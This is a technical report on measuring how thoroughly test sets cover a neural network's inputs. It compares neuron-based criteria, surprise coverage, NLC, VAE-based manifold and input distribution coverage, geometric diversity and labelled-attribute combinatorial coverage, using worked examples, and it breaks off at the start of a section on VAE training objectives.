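# Measuring neural network test coverage over learned features of the input distribution

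## What test coverage means for a neural network

Test coverage measures how much of a program, or of the range of inputs it accepts, a set of tests has exercised. Programmers have long used it to judge whether they have tested software enough. Since 2017, researchers have tried to develop similar measures for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to training data rather than rules a person wrote. Most of these measures are based on the activity of the network's neurons. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, classifies only 12.7% of the criteria it covers as needing only inputs and outputs.

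Input distribution coverage (IDC), from Dola, Dwyer and Soffa's *Input Distribution Coverage* (2023), belongs to that small group. A separate network learns a few features from the training data, and the score is the share of feature combinations that the tests contain. Tests that look nothing like the training data don't count.

### Adequacy in ordinary software

A test adequacy criterion is a rule for deciding when a set of tests is thorough enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, distinguishes two forms, stopping rules and measurements. Both take a program, its specification and a test set. A stopping rule returns true or false, and a measurement returns a number from 0 to 1. Choosing a target score turns a measurement into a stopping rule. Coverage percentages are measurements, so choosing 80% or 100% as the target is a separate decision.

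Suppose a program reads a pressure and a volume. If the pressure is below 10, it enters a block of code, and if the volume is also above 300, it runs a faulty line in that block. A test with pressure 5 and volume 100 enters the block but never reaches the faulty line. Statement coverage, the share of the program's statements that at least one test executes, stays below 100%, and the tester can see which line was missed. Branch coverage is the same measure for the program's jumps from one place to another, and path coverage for whole routes from entry to exit. Some industries require a certain level of coverage. According to *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu et al., 2018), the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C requires 100% statement coverage for two critical levels of software.

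Full coverage still proves little by itself. A line that divides 10 by $x$ runs at $x=2$ and fails at $x=0$, but statement coverage counts it as exercised after a test with $x=2$ alone. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact relationship between a criterion and the reliability of the software that satisfies it "remains unclear".

All of these criteria need access to the code, so testers call them white-box. Black-box criteria ignore the code and divide up the input domain, usually with the help of a specification. For example, if a ticket machine's specification sets half price for children under 12, two thirds for people over 65 and full price for everyone else, a tester can require at least one test from each group.

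### Why neither kind carries over

The code that runs a neural network is mostly multiplication and addition in a fixed order. An `if` statement lets a program skip lines, but in a standard network every neuron computes something on every input. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured line coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test set runs, on fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets that ranged from handwritten digits to malware. Ten randomly picked inputs were enough for 100% line coverage of the Python code on all fifteen, and one input was enough on most of them. Line coverage therefore can't show whether a network's test set is thorough.

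Black-box criteria have a different problem because they need a specification that nobody has written. The format of an image is easy to specify, but almost all of the $2^{4096}$ possible black-and-white pictures of 64 by 64 pixels look like static, and dividing them by pixel value gives meaningless groups. A tester wants groups like "a truck, half hidden, at dusk", and nobody has written down which pixel patterns belong in them.

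### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Pei and colleagues responded by treating a neuron with a high output as the counterpart of a statement that has run. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which outputs 0 for any negative input and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. A neuron that outputs 0 adds nothing to later layers, so there is some sense in which it has not taken part. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons that at least one test drives above a threshold $\tau$:

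$$\mathrm{NC}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ \phi(x,n)>\tau\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $N$ is the set of neurons, $T$ the test set and $\phi(x,n)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. *DeepXplore* prints the formula with "for all" in place of "there exists", which, read literally, would count only neurons that every test activates, but its experiments count neurons that at least one test activates. With the threshold at 0.75, ten random inputs gave neuron coverage below 34% on all fifteen networks. The full set of 10,000 test images of handwritten digits reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on the three digit classifiers. So the score can rise as tests are added, though its value depends a good deal on the threshold.

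One threshold per neuron is crude, since neuron outputs are continuous. Ma and colleagues instead run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. They call the range between these two values the neuron's major function region, and everything outside it the corner-case region. From this they build three criteria at the level of single neurons:

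- k-multisection neuron coverage cuts each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections. The score is the number of sections that some test's output falls into, divided by $k\times|N|$.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts the corner regions, one below $\mathrm{low}_n$ and one above $\mathrm{high}_n$ for each neuron, that some test reaches, and divides by $2\times|N|$.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper corner regions and divides by $|N|$.

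An invented layer of three neurons shows how the numbers come out. Take a threshold of 0 for neuron coverage and $k=4$ sections.

| Neuron | Range on training data | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 to 4 | 0.5 | 4.6 | −0.9 |
| B | 0 to 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| C | −1 to 1 | −0.8 | −0.3 | 1.6 |

Look at tests 1 and 2 alone. A and B exceed 0 at some point and C never does, so neuron coverage is 2/3. Of the twelve sections, the tests reach one for A (its output of 4.6 lies outside the range and counts for no section), two for B and two for C. That makes 5/12. The output of 4.6 is the only one in a corner region, which gives 1/6 for boundary coverage and 1/3 for strong activation. Now add test 3:

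| Criterion | Tests 1 and 2 | Tests 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 67% | 100% |
| 4-multisection neuron coverage | 42% | 42% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 17% | 67% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 33% | 100% |

Test 3 looks like a very good test by three of the four scores, but none of the formulas depends on what kind of input it was. It could be a rare and difficult road scene or it could be static, and in experiments useless inputs do raise these scores. Ma and colleagues wanted the corners covered because defects may occur there as well as in the major region. However, an input that doesn't belong in the test set would also be expected to leave the training range.

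(A smaller oddity: a ReLU neuron never outputs a number below 0. If its lowest training output is 0, no input can reach its lower corner, and a network made only of such neurons can't get past 50% boundary coverage.)

These four scores make up most of what this report calls the "neuron coverage family". Dola and colleagues call them white-box. Guo and colleagues use that term only for criteria that need weights or gradients, and call criteria that need only partial access to the network's internals gray-box. The difference matters little here, because the scores are computed from the internals of the network under test in either case.

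### Out-of-distribution and invalid are different things

Training data come from some distribution over possible inputs. An input is in-distribution if it is probable under that distribution and out-of-distribution if it is very improbable. An input is invalid if it lies outside the domain the network is meant to handle. "Out-of-distribution" and "invalid" mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably and some inputs, such as static, are both.

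A network that reads handwritten digits on envelopes might be trained only on images from people who don't put a bar through their sevens. A barred seven is then improbable under the training distribution, but it is still a seven and the post office will receive some, so it is out-of-distribution and valid. A capital letter O is in-distribution, because as a pattern of pixels it is about as probable as a zero, but it is invalid, because it isn't a digit and the network has no correct answer to give.

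Whether an input is valid depends on what the network is for, which can't be determined from the training images. Pei and colleagues used hand-written constraints to define validity, for example that a camera could physically have produced the image. A program can instead estimate an input's probability under the training distribution, but a criterion that uses this probability as a stand-in for validity will reject some valid inputs, such as the barred seven, and accept some invalid ones, such as the O.

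### A variational autoencoder, step by step

A black-box criterion for images needs variables whose values it can divide up, and Dola and colleagues get them from the training data. They start from the manifold hypothesis, which holds that real-world data concentrate on a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw input. dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes in 64 by 64 pixels, is a clear example because its makers generated it from five features (horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape), so five values determine all 4,096 pixels of an image.

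An autoencoder is a pair of networks that looks for such numbers. The encoder turns an input into a few numbers, the decoder turns those back into an input, and training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. Nothing in this procedure controls where in the space of numbers the inputs end up. A variational autoencoder (VAE) fixes that by working with probability distributions:

1. The encoder takes an input $x$ and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of $k$ latent dimensions. The input now corresponds to a small cloud in the latent space, with $\mu$ at its centre.
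2. The program draws a point $z$ at random from that cloud.
3. The decoder takes $z$ and outputs the parameters of a distribution over inputs, for example the probability that each pixel is white.
4. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average, over the $N$ training inputs, of

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. The second is a penalty. $q(z|x)$ is the cloud, and $p(z)$ is the prior, a fixed distribution that the VAE's designer picks in advance, nearly always a standard normal (mean 0, standard deviation 1) in every dimension. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the cloud is from the prior. For one dimension it works out as

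$$\tfrac12\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

which is 0 when $\mu_j=0$ and $\sigma_j=1$, and about 3.8 when $\mu_j=2$ and $\sigma_j=0.1$.

With only the reconstruction term, the encoder could place its distributions anywhere. The KL term keeps them close to the prior, but on its own it would make them identical for every input, leaving the decoder with no information about the input. When both terms are used, a dimension departs from the prior only where this improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. In a dimension where it doesn't, the KL divergence stays near 0 for every input. Such a noise dimension carries no feature, so a coverage score should leave it out.

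If training goes well, the latent vectors of the training data roughly follow a standard normal distribution, so one can calculate how much probability any region of the latent space holds. The neurons of an ordinary classifier don't allow this. Small steps in the latent space also tend to produce small, sensible changes in the decoded image. One weakness is that the encoder returns a latent vector for any image, even random noise.

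### t-way coverage

If a VAE has ten useful dimensions and a tester divides each into five intervals, covering every combination across all ten dimensions would take $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ tests. Dola and colleagues give an example with the same numbers for ordinary software, using ten variables with five values each.

Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for any $t$ variables, with $t$ small, rather than every combination of all the variables. For $t=2$, ten variables with five values each form 45 pairs with 25 value combinations per pair, or 1,125 in total, and each test covers 45 of them. For $t=3$ the total is 15,000. Even for a small system, this can greatly reduce the number of tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an application that must run on 72 combinations of operating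 system, browser, network protocol, processor and database, and ten tests cover every pair of values.

The case for small $t$ is empirical. The pressure-and-volume bug above needs two values to coincide, and most bugs in real software seem to need no more than that. In a NASA database application that NIST reports on, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. No failure in the systems NIST examined needed more than six. The guide calls these results "not conclusive" and warns that testing pairs alone may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more. The evidence also comes from conventional systems (medical devices, a browser, a server, the database), so applying it to neural networks requires the further assumption that their failures depend on equally few latent dimensions.

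Testers can also measure the combinatorial coverage of a test set that was not designed to cover combinations. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, define total t-way coverage as the proportion of all t-way value combinations that appear in at least one test. Their example has four variables $a,b,c,d$, each 0 or 1, and four tests: 0000, 0110, 1001 and 0111. There are six pairs of variables with four value combinations each, so there are 24 combinations to cover. The tests miss five ($ab=11$, $ac=11$, $ad=10$, $bc=01$ and $bc=10$), so total 2-way coverage is 19/24, or 79%. IDC computes almost the same score, using latent intervals instead of zeros and ones.

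### Two questions for a learned-feature criterion

One can check whether invalid inputs affect the coverage score by adding static, or images unrelated to the network's task, to a test set and seeing whether the score changes.

A coverage score should also predict faults, meaning that test sets with higher coverage should expose more of them. A misprediction is one wrong output, while a fault is an estimated common cause of several. Pei and colleagues point out that small changes to one failing image can produce many failing images with the same root cause, so a raw count of mispredictions can grow without the tests finding anything new. Researchers have seriously disputed whether neuron coverage predicts faults. A learned-feature score that ignores invalid inputs such as static might not predict them either. For example, a score that counted the valid images in a test set would ignore static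 perfectly, but it would rate a thousand near-copies of one easy image as highly as a thousand different images.

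## Choosing the features to measure coverage over

The features for a coverage score can come from a generative model trained on the same data as the network under test, from the network under test itself, or from a network that someone else trained for another purpose. A tester can also write the features by hand. This choice has a large effect on how the score responds to noise and whether it is related to faults.

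### A generative model of the training data

Three years before IDC, *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) used a VAE's latent space in place of the missing specification. If one latent dimension of a VAE for handwritten digits tracks stroke thickness, a tester could divide that dimension into thin, medium and thick ranges and check that the tests include all three.

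Manifold combination coverage does this for every dimension at once. For a VAE with $\kappa$ latent dimensions, cut each dimension into $k$ sections that hold equal probability under the prior. With $k=3$ and a standard normal prior, the cuts lie at about −0.43 and 0.43. The encoder gives each test $x$ a latent vector (the experiments keep the mean and throw away the standard deviation), and this vector falls into one section per dimension. Write $s(x)$ for that list of sections. The score is then

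$$\mathrm{MCC}(T)=\frac{|\{s(x):x\in T\}|}{k^{\kappa}}$$

so each test covers exactly one of the $k^\kappa$ combinations.

Byun and Rayadurgam trained a VAE with eight latent dimensions on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and chose $k=3$, which gives $3^8=6{,}561$ combinations. They measured the coverage of EMNIST, a larger set with 28,000 images of each digit.

| Test set | Manifold combination coverage | Neuron coverage | Neuron boundary coverage |
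|---|---|---|---|
| Images of one digit only (ten such sets) | 14.1–29.9% | 73.3–73.4% | 0.5–6.7% |
| All ten digits | 83.6% | 73.5% | 14.6% |
| The MNIST training set | 88.8% | 73.5% | 0.0% |

A test set containing only ones gets almost the same neuron coverage as a set with all ten digits, while manifold combination coverage rises when the other digits are added. The experiment also measured how strongly the items each criterion counts are associated with the digit in the image, using Cramér's V, a measure of association between two categorical variables that runs from 0 to 1. Cramér's V was 0.83 for latent combinations, 0.42 for neuron boundaries and 0.13 for neuron coverage. This is decent evidence that manifold combination coverage responds to variety, at least in the class label. The experiment involved no invalid images and no faults, and Byun and Rayadurgam call it preliminary and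 their choice of eight dimensions and three sections arbitrary.

The 83.6% deserves a second look. EMNIST has 280,000 digit images, or about 43 for each combination. If their latent vectors really followed the prior, hardly any combination would be empty, but more than a thousand were. So the images don't fill the latent space in the way the prior predicts, and some of the combinations may not correspond to any digit that a person would write. Those combinations stay in the denominator anyway. Noise dimensions would make this much worse. The latent mean hardly moves from 0 in a noise dimension, so every test would land in its middle section, and a single such dimension would put two thirds of all combinations out of reach. (None of the eight dimensions here can have been a pure noise dimension, since the score went well above 33%.)

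The number of interval combinations grows exponentially with the number of latent dimensions. Images more complicated than digits need more dimensions, and a tester may want finer intervals. With 20 intervals in each of 63 dimensions there are $20^{63}\approx10^{82}$ combinations, so ten million tests would cover at most one in $10^{75}$ of them, and the score would round to 0% for any feasible test set. Byun and Rayadurgam mention a $t$-way version, which counts combinations of only $t$ dimensions at a time. They say that $t$ has to be small, but they leave testing this version to later work. For $t=2$, the same 63 dimensions form 1,953 pairs with 400 interval combinations each, so there are 781,200 combinations in total, and each test covers 1,953 of them.

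IDC, by Dola and colleagues, keeps the VAE and the intervals but counts $t$-way combinations, drops the noise dimensions, and excludes from the denominator any combination that no sufficiently probable latent vector can fall into. It also runs every test through an out-of-distribution filter, and only tests that pass count toward coverage. The reason for the filter comes from their earlier paper, *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021), which reviewed existing techniques for testing neural networks and found that none checked whether the tests they generated followed the training distribution. *TEASMA* (2023), a later paper on judging test sets, gives another reason, which is that a VAE's latent representation is usable only for inputs from the distribution it was trained on.

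To use a generative model, the tester needs the training data, or a good sample of it, and time to train the model, but not labels or access to the network under test. (Guo and colleagues list both manifold combination coverage and IDC among the criteria that depend on class labels, but the definition above doesn't use labels.) One VAE can serve every network trained on the same data, so retraining the network doesn't change the score. The tester can also use the VAE's decoder to turn an uncovered combination into an image and see what is missing. According to *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), generators that work in a latent space typically produce more in-distribution tests than those that alter pixels directly.

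The drawback is that the coverage score depends on what the VAE has learned. If the network under test relies on a fine texture that the VAE doesn't reconstruct, the score won't drop even if the tests never vary that texture. A test set also gets the same score for a good network and a bad one, provided they share training data.

### The network's own activations

The main argument for using the tested network's own features is that, if the purpose is to test this particular network, perhaps two inputs should count as different when it processes them differently. Neuron coverage criteria already work this way, and several later criteria look at a whole layer, or several layers, instead of one neuron at a time.

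One objection applies to every coverage score computed over the tested network's own activations. If the network gives almost the same activations for a truck and a van, it may have a fault precisely because it can't tell them apart. But adding the van to a test set that already contains the truck barely raises the score, so the score gives the tester no reason to add it.

**Surprise coverage.** Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed surprise adequacy in 2019. In Guo and colleagues' account, they held that a good test set should range from inputs close to the training set to inputs very different from it. Write $\alpha(x)$ for the activation trace of an input, meaning the list of outputs of some chosen neurons. The surprise of a test is a measure of how far its trace lies from the traces of the training data, and there are three common versions:

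- The likelihood version puts a small Gaussian bump on each training trace, adds the bumps up into an estimated density, and takes the negative logarithm of the density at $\alpha(x)$.
- The distance version finds $x_a$, the nearest training input of the class that the network predicts for $x$, and then $x_b$, the training input of any other class that is nearest to $x_a$. The surprise is the ratio $\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|\,/\,\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|$.
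- The Mahalanobis version measures the distance from $\alpha(x)$ to the mean trace of a class, scaled by how much the traces of that class spread out in each direction.

All three give one number per test. To get a coverage score, the tester picks a maximum $U$, cuts the range from 0 to $U$ into $B$ equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that some test reaches:

$$\mathrm{SC}(T)=\frac{1}{B}\left|\left\{i\in\{1,\dots,B\}:\ \exists x\in T,\ \tfrac{U(i-1)}{B}<\mathrm{SA}(x)\le\tfrac{Ui}{B}\right\}\right|$$

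In an invented example with two neurons, the training data contain two cats with traces (0, 0) and (1, 0), and a dog with trace (4, 0). The network predicts "cat" for three tests with traces (2, 0), (1, 3) and (1, 12). For all three, the nearest cat is the one at (1, 0), which is 3 away from the dog. The tests are 1, 3 and 12 away from that cat, and the distance version divides these distances by 3 to give surprises of 0.33, 1 and 4. With $U=2$ and ten buckets, the first two tests cover one bucket each and the third is above the maximum $U$, so the score is 20%. With $U=5$, the third test also covers a bucket and the score is 30%.

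*Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (2023) says that good tests should be "sufficiently, but not overtly, surprising", and the tester decides what "overtly" means by choosing the maximum surprise $U$. This is a crude filter, because any input below the maximum counts whether or not it is valid. The other weakness is that surprise is a single number. A blurry cat and a cat photographed from above may have the same surprise and so fill the same bucket. With ten buckets, ten well-chosen tests are enough for 100% coverage, however many kinds of cat there are.

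The likelihood and distance versions are also slow to compute because they compare each new test with every training trace. Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, needed over 12 hours to score a single test set with the distance version on ImageNet, a collection of about a million training images in 1,000 classes, while faster criteria took minutes. They also abandoned the Mahalanobis version on ImageNet because it stores a covariance matrix for each class. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* reports that sampling the training data makes surprise efficient to compute on ImageNet. This is consistent with the 12-hour figure, which was for comparison with the full training set.

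*Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025) builds on distance-based surprise coverage. Its "latent space" is the last hidden layer of the network under test, not the latent space of a VAE.

**Combinations of neurons.** DeepCT (2019) applies $t$-way combinatorial testing to the neurons of a layer, treating each as either activated or not. Its "dense" coverage corresponds to the total $t$-way coverage that Kuhn and colleagues defined for ordinary software. "Sparse" coverage is stricter and counts a group of $t$ neurons only once the tests have produced all $2^t$ of its on-off patterns, while $(p,t)$-completeness requires at least a share $p$ of them. For $t=2$, a layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs and 19,800 patterns. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) proposed a similar criterion and justified it by the finding that small combinations account for most failures in conventional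 software. That finding is even harder to apply to individual neurons than to latent dimensions, since a neuron usually has no separate meaning.

DeepConcolic comes closer to measuring coverage over features. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes how the tool runs the training data through the network and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's outputs vary most. It keeps a few directions per layer and cuts each into intervals, assuming that each direction captures something the network has learned. A Bayesian network, here a set of probability tables linking the intervals in one layer to those in the next, then shows which intervals the tests rarely reach. A test set satisfies the criterion when no interval is rare. This method is a lot like IDC, but uses the network's own activations instead of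 a VAE. The default settings are coarse. With two directions per layer and two intervals per direction, three layers give only twelve intervals to cover. DeepConcolic can also reject outliers, but it checks only the tests it generates, so it would not reject images of static that a tester supplies.

### NeuraL Coverage and the two meanings of "distribution-aware"

Yuan and colleagues object to dividing activations into intervals because neurons in a layer work together and their outputs are continuous, so a count of on-off states or buckets loses most of what distinguishes one input from another. They list eight requirements for a coverage criterion: it should use continuous outputs, reflect correlations between neurons, describe how a layer's outputs are distributed, respond to changes in density, make use of training data, run as matrix operations, need little computation to update with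 each new test, and have no settings to tune. Of the thirteen criteria they rate, only their own, NeuraL Coverage (NLC), meets all eight, which is less impressive because they also wrote the list. The list omits a maximum score and protection against invalid inputs, both of which a tester might well want.

NLC adds up variances and covariances. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons, take the covariance of every pair of neurons over the test set (for a neuron paired with itself, this is the variance), average the absolute values, and sum over the layers:

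$$\mathrm{NLC}(T)=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m_l}\sum_{j=1}^{m_l}\left|\mathrm{cov}(n_i,n_j)\right|$$

If a layer has two neurons and two tests give outputs (0, 0) and (2, 2), both variances and the covariance are 1, so the score is 1. A third test at (1, 1) would lower all three to 2/3, but the program keeps the old score because adding a test shouldn't make a test set's score worse. A third test at (10, 10) raises the score to 18.7. As with the neuron coverage family, that test could be random noise.

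To check whether NLC measures diversity, Yuan and colleagues built test sets that they could rank by diversity in advance. One was an ordinary test set. They made the others by taking 100 of its images and producing thousands of copies with faint noise, which adds many images but very little variety. These are the results for ResNet50, an image classifier, on the ten-class image set CIFAR-10. Each number is the increase in coverage beyond that of the training data.

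| Test set | 10-multisection neuron coverage | Distance-based surprise coverage (buckets) | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 different images | 8.89% | 489 | 1.03 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.50% | 3,478 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 images | 40.01% | 831 | 0.05 |

Only NLC put the three sets in the right order. It also did so for two other image classifiers, a text classifier (with shuffled sentences as the copies), and an image generator. The older criteria mostly gave higher scores to larger numbers of tests or to tests further from the training data.

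In their second experiment, Yuan and colleagues used adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make the network fail. They made these from training images so that only the failures would be new, not the content. On ResNet50, NLC rose by 1.0 for the ordinary test set, and by 2.4 and 22.9 for adversarial examples from two methods of attack. Neuron boundary coverage and distance-based surprise coverage rose too, but this may mean little. In a control experiment, Yuan and colleagues added the same kind of perturbation to 1,000 test images without changing the network's predictions. Distance-based surprise coverage rose by 463 buckets for these harmless images, against 146 for the full 10,000 ordinary ones (with wider buckets than in the table). NLC rose by 0.20 for the harmless images, against 1.0 for the ordinary ones. NLC was also the best guide for fuzzing, in which a program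 keeps altering inputs to raise the score, and led to the most errors.

This evaluation is careful and better than most in the field, but it has gaps. Adversarial examples are a special kind of failure, so a score that rises for them may not rise for the failures a network makes on ordinary photographs. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) also finds that adversarial samples add significantly more neuron coverage than benign ones, so the pattern is not limited to image classifiers or to NLC. The sizes of the scores are also hard to interpret. The ordinary CIFAR-10 test set adds 1.03 on ResNet50 and 403.95 on VGG16, another classifier, but these numbers don't show which network was tested more thoroughly.

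Yuan and colleagues call NLC "distribution-aware", and Dola and colleagues used the same term for the work that led to IDC, but they mean different distributions. NLC uses the distribution of a layer's outputs when the tests run through the network, and its score is higher when those outputs spread out. IDC uses the distribution of the inputs and doesn't count tests that are too improbable under it. An image of static might raise the NLC score a great deal but should not change the IDC score.

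### A separate pretrained network

A tester may have neither the network nor its training data. A company that buys a model from a supplier is often in this position. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore take features from VGG-16 instead, a network that others had trained on ImageNet. They run each test image through it, read off the activations after the last convolutional layer, and scale each feature to lie between 0 and 1. If the feature vectors of a test set $S$ are the rows of a matrix $V_S$, its geometric diversity is

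$$G(S)=\det\left(V_S V_S^{\top}\right)$$

which is the squared volume of the box (strictly, the parallelepiped) that the vectors span. Leave the scaling aside and take two tests with feature vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). They are at right angles and $G=1$. Replace the second by (0.8, 0.6, 0), which is more like the first, and the calculation becomes

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}=1-0.64=0.36$$

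The determinant is 0 if the set contains an exact duplicate, so duplicates must be removed before the calculation. It is also 0 if any test's vector is a weighted sum of the others. For example, adding (0.6, 0.8, 0) as a third test gives 0, although it duplicates neither of the first two. For the same reason, the set must be smaller than the number of features. The programs report the logarithm of the determinant because the determinant quickly becomes too large to store.

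Each new test multiplies $G$ by the square of its distance from the space that the earlier vectors span, so the score falls if that distance is below 1. Adding (0, 0, 0.5) to the pair above lowers the score from 0.36 to 0.09, even though it adds a direction the pair lacked. So scores are only comparable between test sets of the same size, and there is no useful maximum to aim for.

Geometric diversity is attractive mostly because it is convenient. It requires no labels, training or access to the network under test. It also tracked faults better than neuron coverage did in Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiments. Unlike the other measures, it compares the tests only with one another and not with an outside domain, so it can't be used to identify what is missing. It also doesn't filter out unusual images, which add volume because they differ from the rest.

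The choice of pretrained network matters too. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) compared CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, with DINOv3, which learned from images alone, for measuring how close artificially altered images come to real photographs taken in adverse conditions. Both networks ranked the alteration methods consistently, but the distances were smaller under CLIP, so an interval width or cut-off tuned on one would be wrong for the other. The images closest to real ones under CLIP came only third when a jury of vision-language models judged whether they were convincing. The study didn't measure coverage, but a coverage score built on such embeddings would have the same problems.

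### Features from language models

For text, the nearest recent counterpart uses sparse autoencoders, which express a language model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is meant to correspond to a concept. *Less is Enough* (2026) selects the features relevant to a task and measures the share of them that a set of texts activates, which is neuron coverage with dictionary features in place of neurons. The paper uses this measure to find gaps in training data, which it fills with synthetic examples, so success there wouldn't show that the measure is a good test adequacy criterion.

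The paper also argues that such features are better than the common alternative, which is to embed each text as a vector, cluster the vectors and count clusters. Two features can belong to one cluster, so a text that has only the first would make the second look covered. This is a fair point, but the proof measures the error of clustering against coverage of dictionary features, so the dictionary can't do worse. It doesn't show that the dictionary's features are the right ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that a sparse autoencoder recovers a concept less reliably if the concept was absent or very rare in its training activations. Coverage doesn't count concepts missing from the dictionary, so tests can miss them and still reach 100%. A VAE has the same problem with features that are rare in its training data, like the bar through a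 seven.

Some coverage criteria from 2026 count things other than learned features. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) counts the pieces of text that a system looks up before it answers. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) uses a language model to work out which requirements in a prompt the tests for a program address. Both criteria are easier to interpret than coverage of a learned feature space because they have a definite list of things to cover, but neither measures how well tests cover a neural network's inputs.

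### Features named by people

The oldest approach is to have someone write down the attributes that matter, label each test with them, and count combinations. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) does this for MNIST, counting pairs of values from three attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed circle, and how dark the image is on a four-level scale. Impossible combinations need attention because, for example, a 1 with a closed circle can't occur, and only ten of the twenty pairs of digit and circle values exist.

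They also want to compare two data sets with each other, without reference to a list of everything possible. For this they use set difference coverage, the share of the $t$-way combinations in data set $A$ that do not appear in data set $B$:

$$\mathrm{SDCC}_t(A,B)=\frac{|A_t\setminus B_t|}{|A_t|}$$

Cody and colleagues trained a classifier on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. Coverage over the three named attributes alone had no correlation with error. That makes sense, because rotating a digit doesn't change its label or circle attributes and barely changes its darkness. So they added a learned attribute by training an autoencoder on upright digits, reducing its latent space to two dimensions, and dividing that space into 25 squares.

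| Rotation | Accuracy | Upright combinations missing from the rotated set | Rotated combinations missing from the upright set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 4% | 7% |
| 30° | 75% | 6% | 5% |
| 45° | 44% | 9% | 10% |
| 60° | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| 75° | 20% | 25% | 7% |
| 90° | 17% | 28% | 9% |

Cody and colleagues present this as refuting earlier critics' claim that coverage doesn't correlate with error on natural inputs. The third column does rise steadily as accuracy falls. But one would expect errors to come from combinations the classifier has never seen, and those are in the last column, which fluctuates between 5% and 10% while accuracy drops sharply. Seven sets that differ only in rotation are also weak evidence about natural inputs from the original distribution. The results for single images are more persuasive. At 45°, the classifier was right on 49% of images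 whose combinations all appeared in the upright data, and on 18% of images with at least one new combination.

A big advantage of named features is that a gap comes with a description ("no dark sevens") that a person can act on. The drawbacks are the labelling work and the risk that nobody thinks to name the feature that matters, as happened here with rotation. The approach is more natural when the inputs already come as a list of parameters, as in simulated driving scenarios. Guo and colleagues describe one criterion that selects the scenario features with the most effect on safety, projects the scenarios onto a plane, and divides the area that the tests span by the total area.

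### The options side by side

Someone who has to compare several networks, or whose supplier won't hand over the network, can't use activations. Someone repairing a single network could plausibly use them, but each round of retraining changes what a score over activations means, so 80% last month isn't comparable to 80% today. A finite maximum also matters, because there is no sensible way to set a target without one. In the table, "needs labels" refers to labels for the tests, and the last column assumes that the training data stay the same.

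| Criterion | Needs access to the network | Needs labels | Filters inputs | Has a finite maximum | Changes when the network is retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold combination coverage | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| IDC | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Surprise coverage | Yes | No, though some versions use the classes of the training data | Only through the maximum $U$ | Yes | Yes |
| DeepCT | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
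| Bayesian-network feature coverage | Yes | No | Only for tests the tool generates | Yes | Yes |
| NLC | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Geometric diversity | No | No | No | No useful one | No |
| Labelled attributes | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |

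## Training the generative model and checking its latent space

To compute IDC, someone has to train a VAE on the tested network's training images and decide whether the result is good enough. Dola and colleagues use only its encoder to score a test set, and the mean that the encoder outputs for an image serves as that image's latent vector. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train several candidate VAEs that differ in training objective, architecture and number of latent dimensions.
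2. In each candidate, find the noise dimensions and drop them.
3. Check how closely the latent vectors of real images follow the standard normal prior in the dimensions that remain.
4. Choose the candidate with the best fit.

The fit to the prior matters because Dola and colleagues use the prior to calculate IDC's intervals and feasible combinations. If real images fall elsewhere in the latent space, the score has the wrong denominator.

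### What each kind of VAE changes

An ordinary VAE trades reconstruction against a KL penalty. Averaged over the data, that penalty splits into three terms:

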